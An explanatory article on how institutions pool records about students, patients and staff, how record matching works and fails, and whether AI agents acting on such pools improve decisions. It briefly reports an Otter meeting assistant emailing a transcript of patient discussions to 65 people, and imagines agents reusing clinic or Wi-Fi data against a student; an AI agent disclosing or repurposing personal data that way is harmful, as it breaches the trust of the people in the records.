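# Pooled institutional records and AI agents that make decisions about people

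## What pooled records are and what an AI agent can do with them

Pooled records are data about the same people that an institution draws from several of its own systems and makes searchable together. Universities, hospitals and large employers have mostly built such pools to report figures such as enrolment by department, bed use and staff turnover. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and calling software tools over several steps. With pooled records, it can look up one person across all the joined data and then take an action that affects that person, such as blocking a course registration, cancelling an appointment or opening a disciplinary case. Specialists in data protection law, computer security and institutional management still debate whether institutions should allow this, and under what limits.

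Every pool of records starts from source systems, the systems in which staff first make and officially keep each record. Examples are the registrar's database for enrolments and grades, the payroll system for wages, and the clinic's system for diagnoses. *When AI Meets Data* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2026), by two data managers at Rowan University in New Jersey, lists the university's student records, financial aid, course schedules, payroll, research activity and facilities data. Most of this data sits in Oracle databases that the university has customised over decades.

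An institution can join its record systems by copying their data into one place or by connecting them. A data lake is a central store that holds copies of raw data of any kind from many source systems. A data warehouse keeps data in ordered tables, and a lakehouse, described in eCampus News' *The state of data in higher education* (2025), is a hybrid of the two. The differences matter little to the people in the records, since all three put copies in one place. An overlay platform instead connects the source systems, giving one view across them without moving everything into a central database.

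Kew-Fickus, a specialist in university data, told EdTech Magazine (2026) that a central repository with nightly updates is enough for most uses, because university data do not change fast. In the same article, Quarnstrom preferred to "modernize in place", starting with a few uses that cut across departments. Real designs mix the two approaches. At Rowan, the AI system sends its queries to a layer of agreed definitions, which reaches the campus databases through an encrypted connection.

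An agent that reads a copy of the records from the night before can block a student's registration at noon over a fee she paid at nine that morning. Edits to the copy don't usually last, because the next update overwrites them. The agent needs separate access to the source system to change an official record.

### Why institutions join records

Much of the motive for pooling records is clerical. EDUCAUSE, an American association for university technology staff, polled people in higher education in June 2025 and received 165 complete responses. The most common reason for modernising data was operational efficiency (58 per cent), ahead of student success and retention (46 per cent). The most common obstacle was data kept in separate departments (51 per cent), and 1 per cent of respondents thought their institution had finished modernising its data. According to EDUCAUSE Review's *EDUCAUSE QuickPoll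 Results* (2025), Amazon's cloud business, which sells data storage, helped to choose the topic and develop the questions. The poll alone would be a poor guide to the sector's needs, but other accounts describe the same frustrations.

At the University of Louisiana Monroe, staff pulled files by hand, cleaned them and compiled each report separately. Even simple figures could require help from IT staff who knew how the old systems fitted together. *Data Governance and Reporting Transformation* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2026) describes four new automated reports. University officials co-wrote the article, which closes by thanking the vendor, K16 Solutions. When it was written, staff had finished validating only the cash report. They had to keep producing the old reports while building the new ones, so the project initially added to their workload.

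Separate systems also produce conflicting figures. At Rowan, "freshmen" can mean students with few credits, students in college for the first time, or the autumn intake that the registrar reports. Pooling the records does not settle which meaning applies. When Rowan's staff asked an early AI system for enrolment, it added up every academic year on record and returned 600,000 students, an error an analyst would have caught immediately. Rowan responded by restricting the AI to vetted datasets, each with written definitions, valid values and a named owner.

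A more serious argument for pooling is that it can bring together warnings held by different people. After the mass shooting at Virginia Tech in April 2007, the review panel found that "no one knew all the information and no one connected all the dots", as quoted by CNA (2025), an American research organisation. *Failure to Communicate Played Role in Va. Tech Tragedy*, an article in Psychiatric News, reports that the university had a Care Team for troubled students, but the campus police were not regular members. The team therefore did not know that the student who later carried out the shooting had threatened suicide, or that the authorities had detained him overnight for psychiatric evaluation. Residence staff had also not passed on several reports about his behaviour.

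English universities face a similar demand. The *National review of HE student suicide deaths* examined universities' reports on suspected suicides and self-harm in the academic year 2023 to 2024. According to the Education Hub's *Supporting students in crisis* (2025), the government responded by calling on universities to strengthen information sharing between academic and non-academic teams.

These cases support sharing information more clearly than building a data lake. The Virginia Tech panel blamed inconsistent readings of privacy law and university policy, which no software would have fixed. Some teachers' concerns did reach the Care Team, but its response was limited. A police officer with a regular seat on the team could have supplied much of the information it lacked.

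### Ana, an invented example

Ana, an invented student, is in her second year at a university that runs a teaching hospital. She works shifts in the university library and is a patient at the hospital's clinic. In October she begins weekly treatment on Tuesday afternoons, at the same time as one of her seminars. Five source systems hold records on her.

| Source system | What it holds on Ana | Why the record exists |
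|---|---|---|
| Registrar | Courses, grades, fees owed, home address | To award her a degree |
| Learning platform | Log-in times, pages opened, work submitted | To deliver her courses |
| Wi-Fi network | Where and when her phone and laptop connect | To get her online |
| Clinic | Diagnosis, prescriptions, notes, appointments kept and missed | To treat her |
| Payroll | Hours worked, sick leave, pay, bank account | To pay her |

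The university teaches Ana, treats her when she is ill and employs her. She disclosed different things in each of these relationships, though an administrator may see one institution with one body of data. She described her symptoms to a doctor to get treatment, and she may have good reason to keep them from the manager who assigns library shifts. She expects her tutor to see her essays and payroll to see her bank details, but not the reverse.

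The Wi-Fi log covers all three relationships, and Ana never knowingly added anything to it. It records her phone connecting at the hospital every Tuesday at two, so anyone who can read the log can guess that she is having treatment, even without access to the clinic's notes.

### What an agent adds

Researchers have no standard definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare the wording of two leading developers. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. Someone gives the agent a goal, and the language model breaks it into smaller tasks. For each task, the model calls a tool, which is a function that retrieves information, such as a database query, or sends it out, such as a booking command. The model then uses the tool's result to choose the next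 step.

The institution decides which tools to connect to the agent. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) observes in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that agents commonly have access to internal email, meeting notes, reports and customer databases. This material includes data on people who have nothing to do with the task.

Suppose Ana's university sets up three agents. A retention agent tries to keep students from dropping out, a scheduling agent fills the clinic's appointments, and a rostering agent staffs the library. Each could serve Ana better with records from outside its own department. The scheduling agent could use her timetable to find a treatment slot that doesn't clash with her seminar. The rostering agent could use her exam dates to avoid giving her a late shift before an exam. The retention agent's users would learn from the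 clinic's calendar why she has stopped attending on Tuesdays. But if the rostering agent could see the same calendar, it could give her fewer shifts because she is ill.

An AI agent can be involved in a case at four levels. At the lowest level, it answers questions. For example, an adviser asks how many seminars Ana has missed, and the agent looks up the number. Rowan's first prototype worked at this level. The model received descriptions of the database tables and wrote a query, but a separate application checked the query and ran it through a read-only account.

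The next level is flagging a person. Nobody has asked about Ana, but the retention agent marks her as likely to leave. A flag can determine whose case an adviser opens first, even though it doesn't require anyone to act.

At the third level, the agent recommends an action. It might propose a hold that stops Ana from registering for the spring until she meets an adviser. Rowan is designing its advising application to stop at this level, where the software prepares an action, shows the adviser a summary and waits for confirmation. Rowan's policy also lets staff approve transactions in bulk, and in a large batch any one student may get very little scrutiny.

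At the fourth level, the agent carries out the action itself by changing a source system, which is called write-back. The retention agent places the hold in the registrar's database. The scheduling agent cancels Ana's Tuesday slot, or the rostering agent takes her off the December rota. Rowan's data managers warn that a poorly tuned system could mistake a user's ordinary request for an instruction to drop a student or change a grade.

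How closely staff supervise an agent is a separate matter. Engineers have long graded automation by the human's role in it, beginning with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for undersea remote operation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) covers this history. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice, independent of the agent's capability. The retention agent could therefore write to the registrar's database while an adviser approves each hold or only watches. The paper defines the user as whoever makes the initial request. Here that is the adviser, so even close control by the user gives Ana no control.

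### When an action is consequential

A consequential action is one that affects a person's study, care, job, money or legal position. Some write-backs, such as correcting a misspelt street name, are not consequential. A recommendation can do as much harm as a write-back if a hurried adviser accepts it without reading it. An email to the library manager about Ana's treatment changes no source system, but the disclosure can't be undone once the manager has read it. The AEPD lists sending communications, along with payments and permanent deletion, among the irreversible actions that should require human approval.

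The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), whose main duties begin on 1 January 2027, draws a similar line. It defines a consequential decision as a "decision, determination, or action" bearing on access to education, employment, health care and several other fields. It also covers software that scores, ranks or recommends, if the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. It exempts routine scheduling that does not materially influence access to a service. Moving Ana's appointment by an hour would probably be exempt under that wording, but giving away the only slot she can attend might not be.

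Purpose limitation is the legal rule that an organisation may not use data it collected for a stated purpose for an incompatible one. Function creep is the gradual or sudden use of data or a system for purposes other than those an institution introduced it for. Koops (2021) calls this change "imperceptibly transformative" in *The concept of function creep*.

The university logs Ana's Wi-Fi connections to run its network. If the retention agent uses that log to estimate her attendance, the log becomes an attendance register, even though the university has collected no new data. A loosely worded purpose makes this reuse easier to defend. "Supporting students", for example, could cover the Wi-Fi log, the clinic's notes and the payroll file. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, warns of organisations setting overly broad purposes to accommodate open-ended agents and connecting agents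 to databases that their tasks do not require.

The AEPD suggests starting the analysis by picturing a human assistant who does the same work with the same data. In Ana's case, that would be a retention officer who goes to the clinic and asks for her file. The receptionist could ask why, but an agent with access to the pooled records is asked only if the university has built a check into the system.

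## How records from separate systems are matched to one person

Before an agent can look Ana up across five systems, the university has to work out which records are hers. The registrar identifies her by a student number, the clinic by a patient number and payroll by an employee number. Record matching is the task of deciding whether two records in different systems describe the same person.

Matching records would be easy if each person had only one ID number, but universities struggle to maintain this. Tulane University's *Dear Banner Bestie* (2025) explains that duplicate numbers arise in admissions, in hiring and after incomplete searches, often because someone gave different names or addresses at different entry points. Case Western Reserve University (2024) had corrected more than 1,000 sets of duplicates but could not correct thousands more because the records held too little identifying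 information.

### Extracting and cleaning the records

Matching starts with extraction, in which software copies records out of the source systems or queries them in place. Washington University in St. Louis' *University-Wide Analytics Use Case Scenarios* describes a data lake that takes in clinical notes, financial data and registrar records. Engineers often keep such copies in stages. *Giving healthcare data meaning with ontology and AI agents* (Iurchenko, 2026) describes three layers for hospital data. The "bronze" layer holds the data as they arrived, the "silver" layer holds a cleaned and standardised version, and the "gold" layer holds a version arranged for reports. A pool built this way could hold three copies of Ana's address.

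Standardising means putting the same fact into the same form everywhere. A clinic's 03/04/2006 and a registrar's 04/03/2006 may be the same day. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested matching on four health datasets in Indiana. Accuracy by age differed between datasets, apparently more because of how each recorded birth dates than because of the patients.

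Names are harder to match reliably. *Before the Pandemic and Generative AI* (2026) matched the high schools that Texas students had attended to a national list by how similar the school names were. With a minimum similarity score of 0.80 out of 1, the software accepted a sixth-grade school and an entire school district as high schools. The researchers threw out that round and concluded that even high-scoring name matches are unreliable unless the city also matches.

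Comparing every record in one system with every record in another takes too long. A registrar with 50,000 students and a hospital with 50,000 patients have 2.5 billion possible pairs of records. Most systems therefore use blocking, which means comparing only records that share something, such as a birth year. Binette and Steorts (2022) point out in *(Almost) all of entity resolution* that the software automatically treats records in different blocks as different people. One wrong digit in Ana's birth year could put her records in different blocks, so the software would not compare them.

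### The odds of a match

The simplest matchers follow fixed rules. Under Boston University's *Identity Matching and Attributes* (2023), two records are an "exact match" if they agree on at least four of five fields: first name, last name, birth date, email, and Social Security or passport number. Records that agree only on last name and birth date are a "potential match". Such rules rarely match records from two different people, but they miss many true matches because any typing error can stop a field from agreeing, as *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* explains. They also don't estimate how likely a match is to be correct.

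Probabilistic matching supplies one. Howard Newcombe and colleagues automated it in 1959 to link Canadian birth and marriage records, at about ten records a minute, and the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter gave it a formal theory in 1969. For each field, the method needs two numbers. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people marry, move house and mistype. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. Each field that agrees multiplies the odds of a match by m/u:

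odds after comparison = starting odds × (m₁/u₁) × (m₂/u₂) × …

A field that disagrees multiplies the odds by (1 − m)/(1 − u), which lowers them.

Suppose the clinic holds a record for Ana, and the registrar holds 50,000 student records, exactly one of which is hers. Before any comparison, the odds that a given student record is hers are 1 to 49,999.

| Field that agrees | m | u | m/u | Odds of a match | Probability |
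|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 49,999 | 0.002% |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.005 | 190 | 1 to 263 | 0.4% |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 0.0005 | 1,940 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.01 | 80 | 590 to 1 | 99.8% |

If two records were linked on surname and birth date alone, about one link in eight would be wrong. If the postcodes also matched, the link would almost certainly be right. But if Ana, a student, gave the registrar her parents' address and the clinic her term-time one, the postcodes won't match, and the estimated probability that the records belong to the same person drops to about 60 per cent.

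How strongly agreement on a field suggests a match depends heavily on the field and the population. For English hospital admissions, *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* put the probability that two records of the same person agree on postcode at only 0.68, but the probability for records of different people at 0.00001, so agreement multiplies the odds of a match by 68,000. Agreement on sex multiplies them by 1.8. Agreement on birth date is weaker evidence among students than in a whole town, because most students were born within a few years of each other. Better systems also give more weight to agreement on rare values. In a worked example in the tutorial *Probabilistic record linkage*, agreement on the surname Smith multiplies the odds by 1.6, and agreement on Sayers by 5.

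Fellegi and Sunter proposed two cut-offs. The software links pairs of records above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and leaves the rest to a person. Under the procedure in *Resolving a fuzzy match*, from the University of California, San Francisco, a staff member compares the records, then either attaches an existing ID number or creates a new one. Fellegi and Sunter proved that their rule keeps this uncertain middle group as small as possible for any chosen error rates. The actual error rates often differ from the chosen ones. Binette and Steorts recount that staff matching the 1990 US census to a follow-up survey set the cut-offs by "eyeballing" lists of pairs.

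### Twins and families

One reason for the gap is that the multiplication only works if the fields are independent. Among pairs of records from different people, agreement on one field must not make agreement on another more likely, but it does when some of those pairs are relatives.

Suppose Ana has a twin at the same university who gives the same home address. The calculation gives odds of about 590 to 1 that the clinic's record for Ana matches her, and the same odds that it matches her twin. Only one of them can be Ana, so the true odds on this evidence are even. The mistake comes from multiplying the three values of u, which gives another student a 1 in 40 million chance of agreeing with Ana on everything. A single twin among the 49,999 other students raises that chance to about 1 in 50,000, or 800 times higher.

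First names distinguish most twins, but not those with similar names. Tulane warns its staff that an apparent duplicate record may belong to a twin. Parents and children share a surname and a postcode, and sometimes a first name. Unrelated students in the same hall of residence also share a postcode.

Current matching software still relies on the assumption that fields are independent. *FlexRL* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, warns users when two fields are associated, such as sex and occupation, and suggests merging them or dropping one. *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors* (Cardinal, Moore and colleagues, 2023) describes a matcher built at an NHS trust in Cambridgeshire. It has a more direct safeguard, which is to require the best candidate to outscore the runner-up by a set margin. If two candidates score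 alike, as twins would on the fields being compared, the software links neither.

### How often matching goes wrong

Matching software can make a false match, which joins records from two different people, or miss a match between records that belong to the same person. Researchers use precision, the share of links that are correct, to measure false matches, and recall (also called sensitivity), the share of true matches that the software finds, to measure missed ones. Loosening the threshold for accepting a match usually raises recall but lowers precision.

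The most detailed recent figures come from two Los Angeles hospital systems whose main hospitals are five miles apart. *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system* (Bell, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) covers 849,157 UCLA Health patients whose records UCLA's software had looked for at Cedars-Sinai. Both institutions use Epic, a common hospital record system with its own rule-based matcher. The matcher's precision was 99.6 per cent, with an estimated 639 false matches among 154,276 links. Its recall was only 61.5 per cent, meaning it missed nearly two in five of the matches that either of the two matching systems tested could find. It probably missed a larger share than that, because the study did not count matches that both systems missed.

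The other system was a machine-learning matcher from the company Datavant, which compares scrambled codes instead of readable names. At its middle threshold it reached 99.4 per cent precision and 92.2 per cent recall. Most of the gain came from Social Security numbers, which the hospitals had kept out of Epic's matcher to protect privacy. The false matches that reviewers found involved twins, or people with similar common names who shared a birth date. Double-barrelled surnames, typing errors and changed contact details led to missed matches.

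Bell and colleagues consider Epic's low recall consistent with a wish to avoid false merges, which are hard to undo. Cardinal and colleagues explicitly made the same choice, penalising a false match 20 times as heavily as a missed one. Their software correctly identified 96.5 per cent of the people it should have found and misidentified 0.25 per cent.

Matching accuracy varies widely between methods and sets of records. When the Office for National Statistics linked England and Wales's 2021 census to NHS patient records, it estimated precision at 99.95 per cent and recall at 99.99 per cent. *FlexRL* compares eight methods on an Italian household survey with 898 true links, using each method's default decision rule. One method found 20 of the links and made no false ones, while another found 721 but also made 339,232 false ones. An institution that buys matching software therefore learns little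 from a vendor's accuracy figure until it tests the software on its own records.

Measured rates of false matches in university records are harder to find than counts of duplicates, so nobody can say with confidence how often one student's records are matched to another student in a campus pool.

Language models can also match records. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested a language-model matcher on North Carolina voter records with changed addresses. The matcher scored 97.5 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 97.4 for Splink and 96.7 for fastLink, two established probabilistic programs. The gap was wider on a mixed set of records from five domains, where the language-model matcher scored 86.0, Splink 81.5 and fastLink 78.4.

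Language models can make more false matches as the profile they are matching against grows. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, asked models whether a new record belonged to a company whose verified records they could see. Six open-weight models wrongly accepted records from similarly named companies 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points more often when they saw sixteen verified records instead of one. One false match also made the next more likely. Qwen3-32B accepted 65 per cent of a wrong company's other records once one of them was in the profile, compared with 33 per cent before. Seeing more verified records did not raise the rate of false matches in a second dataset, where a full address was enough to identify a company. A full birth date might protect people's records in a similar way, but the experiment did not include people.

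### Who bears the errors

The Office for National Statistics found that people aged 20 to 29 (a group that includes many students), men, ethnic minorities and residents of London or Cardiff were the most under-represented in its census link. In Cambridgeshire, Cardinal and colleagues' software was less likely to correctly link younger people, people from deprived areas and people with a placeholder postcode, which can indicate homelessness. But it did better for patients of Black or mixed ethnicity, so the groups that are linked less well differ between systems.

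Barboi and colleagues checked the Indiana matcher, a version of Fellegi and Sunter's method, against 62,000 record pairs that people had reviewed by hand. Its sensitivity ranged from 0.70 to 0.97 across age groups. The evidence on race is less clear, since the lowest sensitivity is 0.85 in the abstract but 0.58 in the results section. Barboi and colleagues conclude that accuracy differs between demographic groups, but the significant gaps they report are mostly between datasets. In every group compared, the matcher did worse on newborn and death records than on general hospital records. Missing and conflicting fields seem to explain much of this, and some groups' records have more of them.

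A missed match could hide a patient's allergy from a doctor, while a false match could put someone else's diagnosis in the patient's file. DARE UK's *NHS England Engagement Series* distinguishes estimating population trends, where a little error may be tolerable, from identifying individuals for support, where the same error affects a particular person. An AI agent that relies on a false match may change the wrong student's record.

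Georgia's "exact match" law required voter registrations to agree exactly with driver or Social Security records. Binette and Steorts describe how a typing error or a variant spelling could put a registration on hold, and one analysis found that the burden could fall mainly on non-white voters.

### Merging records and naming what they describe

After matching records, the software merges them into a single profile. If the clinic and the registrar hold different addresses for Ana, the software needs a rule for choosing one or keeping both. Indiana University (2020) gives each student a "unified" ID in its data warehouse and displays the original IDs beside it, which makes a bad merge easier to reverse.

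Merging duplicate records inside the source systems is slower. Under Tulane University's *Resolving duplicate TUIDs*, each office moves its own data to the number being kept, in a set order, and the registrar cannot predict when the work will finish. At the University of Colorado, resolving one duplicate can take the payroll team up to an hour and a half and the team that connects the databases up to two hours.

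The last layer, which vendors call an ontology, is a map of the things an institution deals with, the relations between them and the actions that software may take on them. It lets an agent act through a pool of records that was built for reports. In Ana's case, the map would show that a student enrols in a course, that a hold blocks a student's registration, and that an adviser may release a hold. CollegeVine's *Ontology*, a product description from a company that sells AI software to universities, lists students, courses, grants, holds and payments among the things on its map. The map also connects actions such as releasing a hold to the source system where the change takes effect.

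CollegeVine also advertises that its agents scan source systems for new kinds of data and connect them to all related data, with no manual modelling. Iurchenko, however, writes that a hospital might treat a customer number and a patient number as equivalent in one business context, but someone has to define that link explicitly because the two are not interchangeable everywhere. Automatic linking saves work, but it can also connect payroll records to clinic records before anyone has considered whether they should be linked.

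### Copying records or leaving them in place

| | Data lake | Overlay platform |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Staff must find and delete every copy, including cleaned versions and backups | Deleting the source record removes it from later queries, unless the platform has stored a copy |
| Correction | A correction reaches the pool at the next update | A correction shows up in the next query |
| Access | The lake needs its own permissions | The source system's permissions can still apply, if the platform passes on who is asking |

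The British research service CPRD receives copies of GP records without names or NHS numbers and publishes them as quarterly snapshots, according to *Linking primary care data from Clinical Practice Research Datalink to secondary care* (Chan, Barnett and colleagues, 2026). When a patient opts out, CPRD stops receiving new data about them and they no longer appear in its products. A patient who moves between participating practices gets a new code while the old one stays in the database, so the same person can appear more than once.

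An overlay avoids most of this copying, but it still has to store which records belong to the same person. Epic's matcher queries nearby hospitals the evening before an appointment and leaves the records where they are. Once it links a patient to a record at another hospital, it stops searching there for that patient, so a false link can persist even though no data has moved.

The choice of design only partly determines who can see a student's data. Washington University masks student data in its lake and grants access according to each adviser's role. An overlay that reads every source system through one account with unrestricted access would protect Ana's data less well.

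### What a join reveals

Suppose payroll records show that Ana stopped taking Tuesday shifts in October, and the learning platform shows that she stopped opening her Tuesday seminar's pages the same week. Either change alone could have many explanations, but together they suggest a regular Tuesday commitment. If the Wi-Fi log also shows her at the hospital on Tuesdays, an AI agent could infer that the commitment is there, even if the clinic's records are locked.

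Joined data is valuable for research for the same reason. *Trends in incidence of self-harm, neurodevelopmental and mental health conditions* linked Welsh university enrolments to GP and hospital records to compare students' rates of self-harm with those of the general population. In the United States, *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* matched 5.86 million patients to census data. The patient records alone showed how many race fields were blank, but matching them to the census showed that the field was blank more often for Asian, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients than for others. This helps a hospital find a gap in its data, but the same match could also fill in the race of a patient who had chosen not to give it.

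Some inferences go beyond anything the person disclosed. *Before the Pandemic and Generative AI* joined students' home ZIP codes to a dataset on neighbourhoods to study child poverty and first-year college results. An address that a student gave so the university could write to her can be used to estimate how poor her childhood surroundings were.

Removing names does not always prevent records from being matched. *Maternal characteristics and neonatal outcomes in twin pregnancies in Brazil* identified twins in public birth records that contained no identifier for the mother, by looking for births that agreed on ten details, including the mother's age, occupation and schooling. CPRD gives each patient a code that works only within its own data, so users cannot use the code to match patients to datasets from other providers.

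### When a field loses its label

A record's purpose is clear in its source system. Anyone who opens the payroll system knows that Ana's sick leave is there so that the university can pay her correctly. When software copies the number of days into a table of student indicators under the heading "absences", the table no longer shows why they were recorded. The retention agent may then interpret Ana's six days of illness as a sign that she is losing interest.

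Barboi and colleagues note that some institutions fill in the race field of a newborn's health record from the birthing parent. In a joined table, that entry looks the same as an answer a patient gave about herself. To prevent this, an institution has to copy each field's origin, date and purpose along with its value, and keep them attached through every cleaning and merging step. If the label on Ana's sick leave is lost, a permission check that depends on labels will let the record through as ordinary attendance data.

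## Where agents already act on pooled records, and whether decisions improve

UC San Diego, Rowan University and NHS England, the national body for England's health service, have each published accounts of software that works across their record systems to answer questions, flag cases or prepare actions. None of the accounts describes the software changing a person's record without staff approval, although some vendors promise software that completes tasks on its own.

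### Universities

UC San Diego runs TritonGPT, a set of AI assistants for its 38,000 employees, and is extending it to students. One component, the Enterprise Data Agent, is meant to answer questions using the university's data warehouse. *Ushering in a New Era of AI-Driven Data Insights at UC San Diego* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2025), written by three of the university's technology managers, describes how the agent handles a question about changes in research spending over three quarters. The agent picks out the dates and categories, a language model turns them into a database query, and the system checks the user's permissions before fetching any data. The university planned to launch the agent with finance data, and the managers say the design could extend to student, research, facilities and employee data.

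Rowan's working system is a chatbot that tells students and staff which courses are offered, when they meet and whether places are left. Rowan kept student and faculty data out of the chatbot, though some students asked for it. When Rowan's data managers wrote about the project in EDUCAUSE Review, they were still building the advising application that would prepare actions for staff to confirm.

*Higher Education Is Asking the Wrong Question About AI* (2026), which the vendor CollegeVine provided to EDUCAUSE as a commercial partner, promises AI that "does the work itself", including running the verification queue and building the schedule. If that queue holds financial aid applications, a mistake could delay a student's money. A university considering such a system would want to ask one already using it which steps the software completes alone and how often staff have to reverse them.

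### Hospitals

The largest health example is the NHS Federated Data Platform. A group of companies led by the American firm Palantir supplies it to England's hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. In *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, Powell (2026) describes it as an overlay platform with a separate version for each trust. By the end of May 2026, 139 trusts were using it.

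Some tools on the NHS Federated Data Platform check waiting lists against agreed criteria and flag entries that may no longer belong there, such as duplicates or patients who have died. Clinicians then decide whether to remove them. According to NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026), 993,477 people had come off waiting lists through one of these tools by the end of March 2026. Many had already been treated, moved abroad or changed their minds. But staff could also remove a patient by mistake, leaving them waiting for an appointment that never comes. NHS England gives no count of mistaken removals alongside this total.

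These tools follow set criteria, so they are not AI agents in the sense used here. But they show what happens when a health service joins records and flags people for staff to deal with, and an agent could also do the joining and flagging.

Evidence on actual AI agents in hospitals is weaker. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health care security and AI officials, which found that 28 per cent of their organisations regularly used agents and another 44 per cent were testing them. The survey was done for Imprivata, a security company that stands to gain from concern about agents. The headline figures also don't distinguish agents that look up a bed number from agents that change a doctor's order.

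Agents can also cause harm without accessing a record system. In 2024, an automated assistant from the transcription service Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

### Workplaces

UC San Diego also uses TritonGPT to draft job descriptions and answer employees' questions about benefits and leave. Neither task requires the software to change an employee's file. The university says TritonGPT's heaviest users spend 60 per cent less time drafting job descriptions, but it gives no comparison group. It describes no agent that alters anyone's pay, hours or employment status, as the rostering agent in Ana's library could if it had write-back.

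| System | Records it reads | What the software does alone | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego's data agent | Data warehouse, starting with finance | Writes and runs a query within the user's permissions | Ask the question and use the answer |
| Rowan's course chatbot | Courses, timetables, free places | Answers questions | Use the answer |
| Rowan's advising application (in development) | Several systems, including students' progress | Looks up records and prepares actions | Confirm each action or approve a batch |
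| NHS waiting-list tools | Hospital waiting lists | Flag entries that meet set criteria | Check entries and remove them |

These institutions report no confirmed case of an agent taking a consequential action on pooled records on its own. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because an institution cannot report an agent it doesn't know about. In the Imprivata survey, 72 per cent of health officials said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department.

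### The MAAPS advising trial

Pooled data could still improve decisions that people make. The largest randomised test of this in universities is Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), which Georgia State University led at 11 large public universities in the United States. It began in autumn 2016, long before today's agents, but it tested the hope behind retention agents, that early warnings from student data will help advisers keep students in college.

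*MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) evaluated the trial after six years. The students in it were low-income or had parents who had not been to university. A randomly assigned control group received their university's usual advising, and the others also had a dedicated adviser, who usually looked after no more than 150 students, far fewer than normal. The adviser helped each student plan a degree, received alerts that came partly from an analytics system, and contacted students who seemed to be going off course.

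Among the 10,037 students in the final analysis, 70 per cent of both the advised group and the control group had graduated. The share who had either graduated or were still enrolled at least half-time was 76 per cent in the advised group and 77 per cent in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Georgia State did better than its partners, with 68 per cent of advised students graduating, compared with 61 per cent of the control group. Almost all the gain was among Black students, whose graduation rate was 70 per cent with the programme and 55 per cent without it. The alert system did not use race, but Black students had more contact with the programme's advisers than other students, which may partly explain the result. At the University of California, Riverside, persistence was five percentage points lower in the advised group. The other nine universities showed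 no significant effect on either outcome.

Results from single universities need some caution. The evaluators called a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 10% of the time. They made 22 comparisons, covering two outcomes at each of 11 universities, so about two would pass that test even if the programme had no effect anywhere. Georgia State's gain is more believable than most such results because the programme's effect there differed clearly from its effect at the other ten universities combined. Georgia State was also the only university to run the programme for all six years. The others stopped after three, and some had never managed to offer every part of it. Rossman and colleagues blame the disappointing overall result on these problems and on the pandemic.

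The University Innovation Alliance, the group of universities that ran the trial, reported in *Proactive Advising* that early results, as of autumn 2019, were positive at five campuses and statistically significant at three of them. By the sixth year, only Georgia State had a significant gain.

Georgia State's advised students received alerts together with a degree plan and an adviser who had time to see them, so even its success does not show that the data made the difference. A trial could isolate the value of the data by giving both groups the same advisers and only one group the alerts, but MAAPS did not do this.

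Personal help may account for much of the benefit in programmes of this kind. College Possible's *New Study Shows Coaching Significantly Boosts College Enrollment and Graduation Rates* reports a randomised trial of its coaching for low-income students in Texas. After six years, students assigned to coaching were up to 6.3 percentage points more likely to have a bachelor's degree. This figure comes from the charity's own announcement. It is not directly comparable with the MAAPS results because the coaching also increased the number of students who started college.

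### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's schools provide a closer test of prediction itself. From 2012 to 2023 the state ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each pupil and their school, including test scores, family income and race, to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. Staff could log on to see each pupil's score and a label of low, moderate or high risk.

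Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the predictions for about 215,000 pupils against what later happened. Nearly 97 per cent of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those labelled moderate-risk and under 70 per cent of those labelled high-risk. The system gave a pupil who graduated on time a better score than one who did not about 80 per cent of the time.

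The predictions were less reliable when comparing pupils from different groups. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80 per cent, the predicted chance of graduating was around 35 per cent for White pupils and closer to 60 per cent for non-White pupils. A school that worked down the list from the lowest score would therefore have reached these White pupils first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out.

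Perdomo and colleagues used regression discontinuity to estimate whether the labels helped pupils. The state labeled a pupil high-risk if their score, after a small allowance for error, fell below 0.785. Pupils just below this cutoff were much like those just above it, except that schools had a reason to attend to the labeled pupils first. Comparing the two groups' outcomes therefore gives an estimate of the label's effect.

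| Change in label | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95 per cent confidence interval | Pupils compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

A five-point gain would be valuable. It is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the data are also consistent with no benefit, even though the analysis included only districts that used the system. The method also measures the effect only for pupils near the cutoff, so it cannot show whether a high-risk label helped those with the worst scores.

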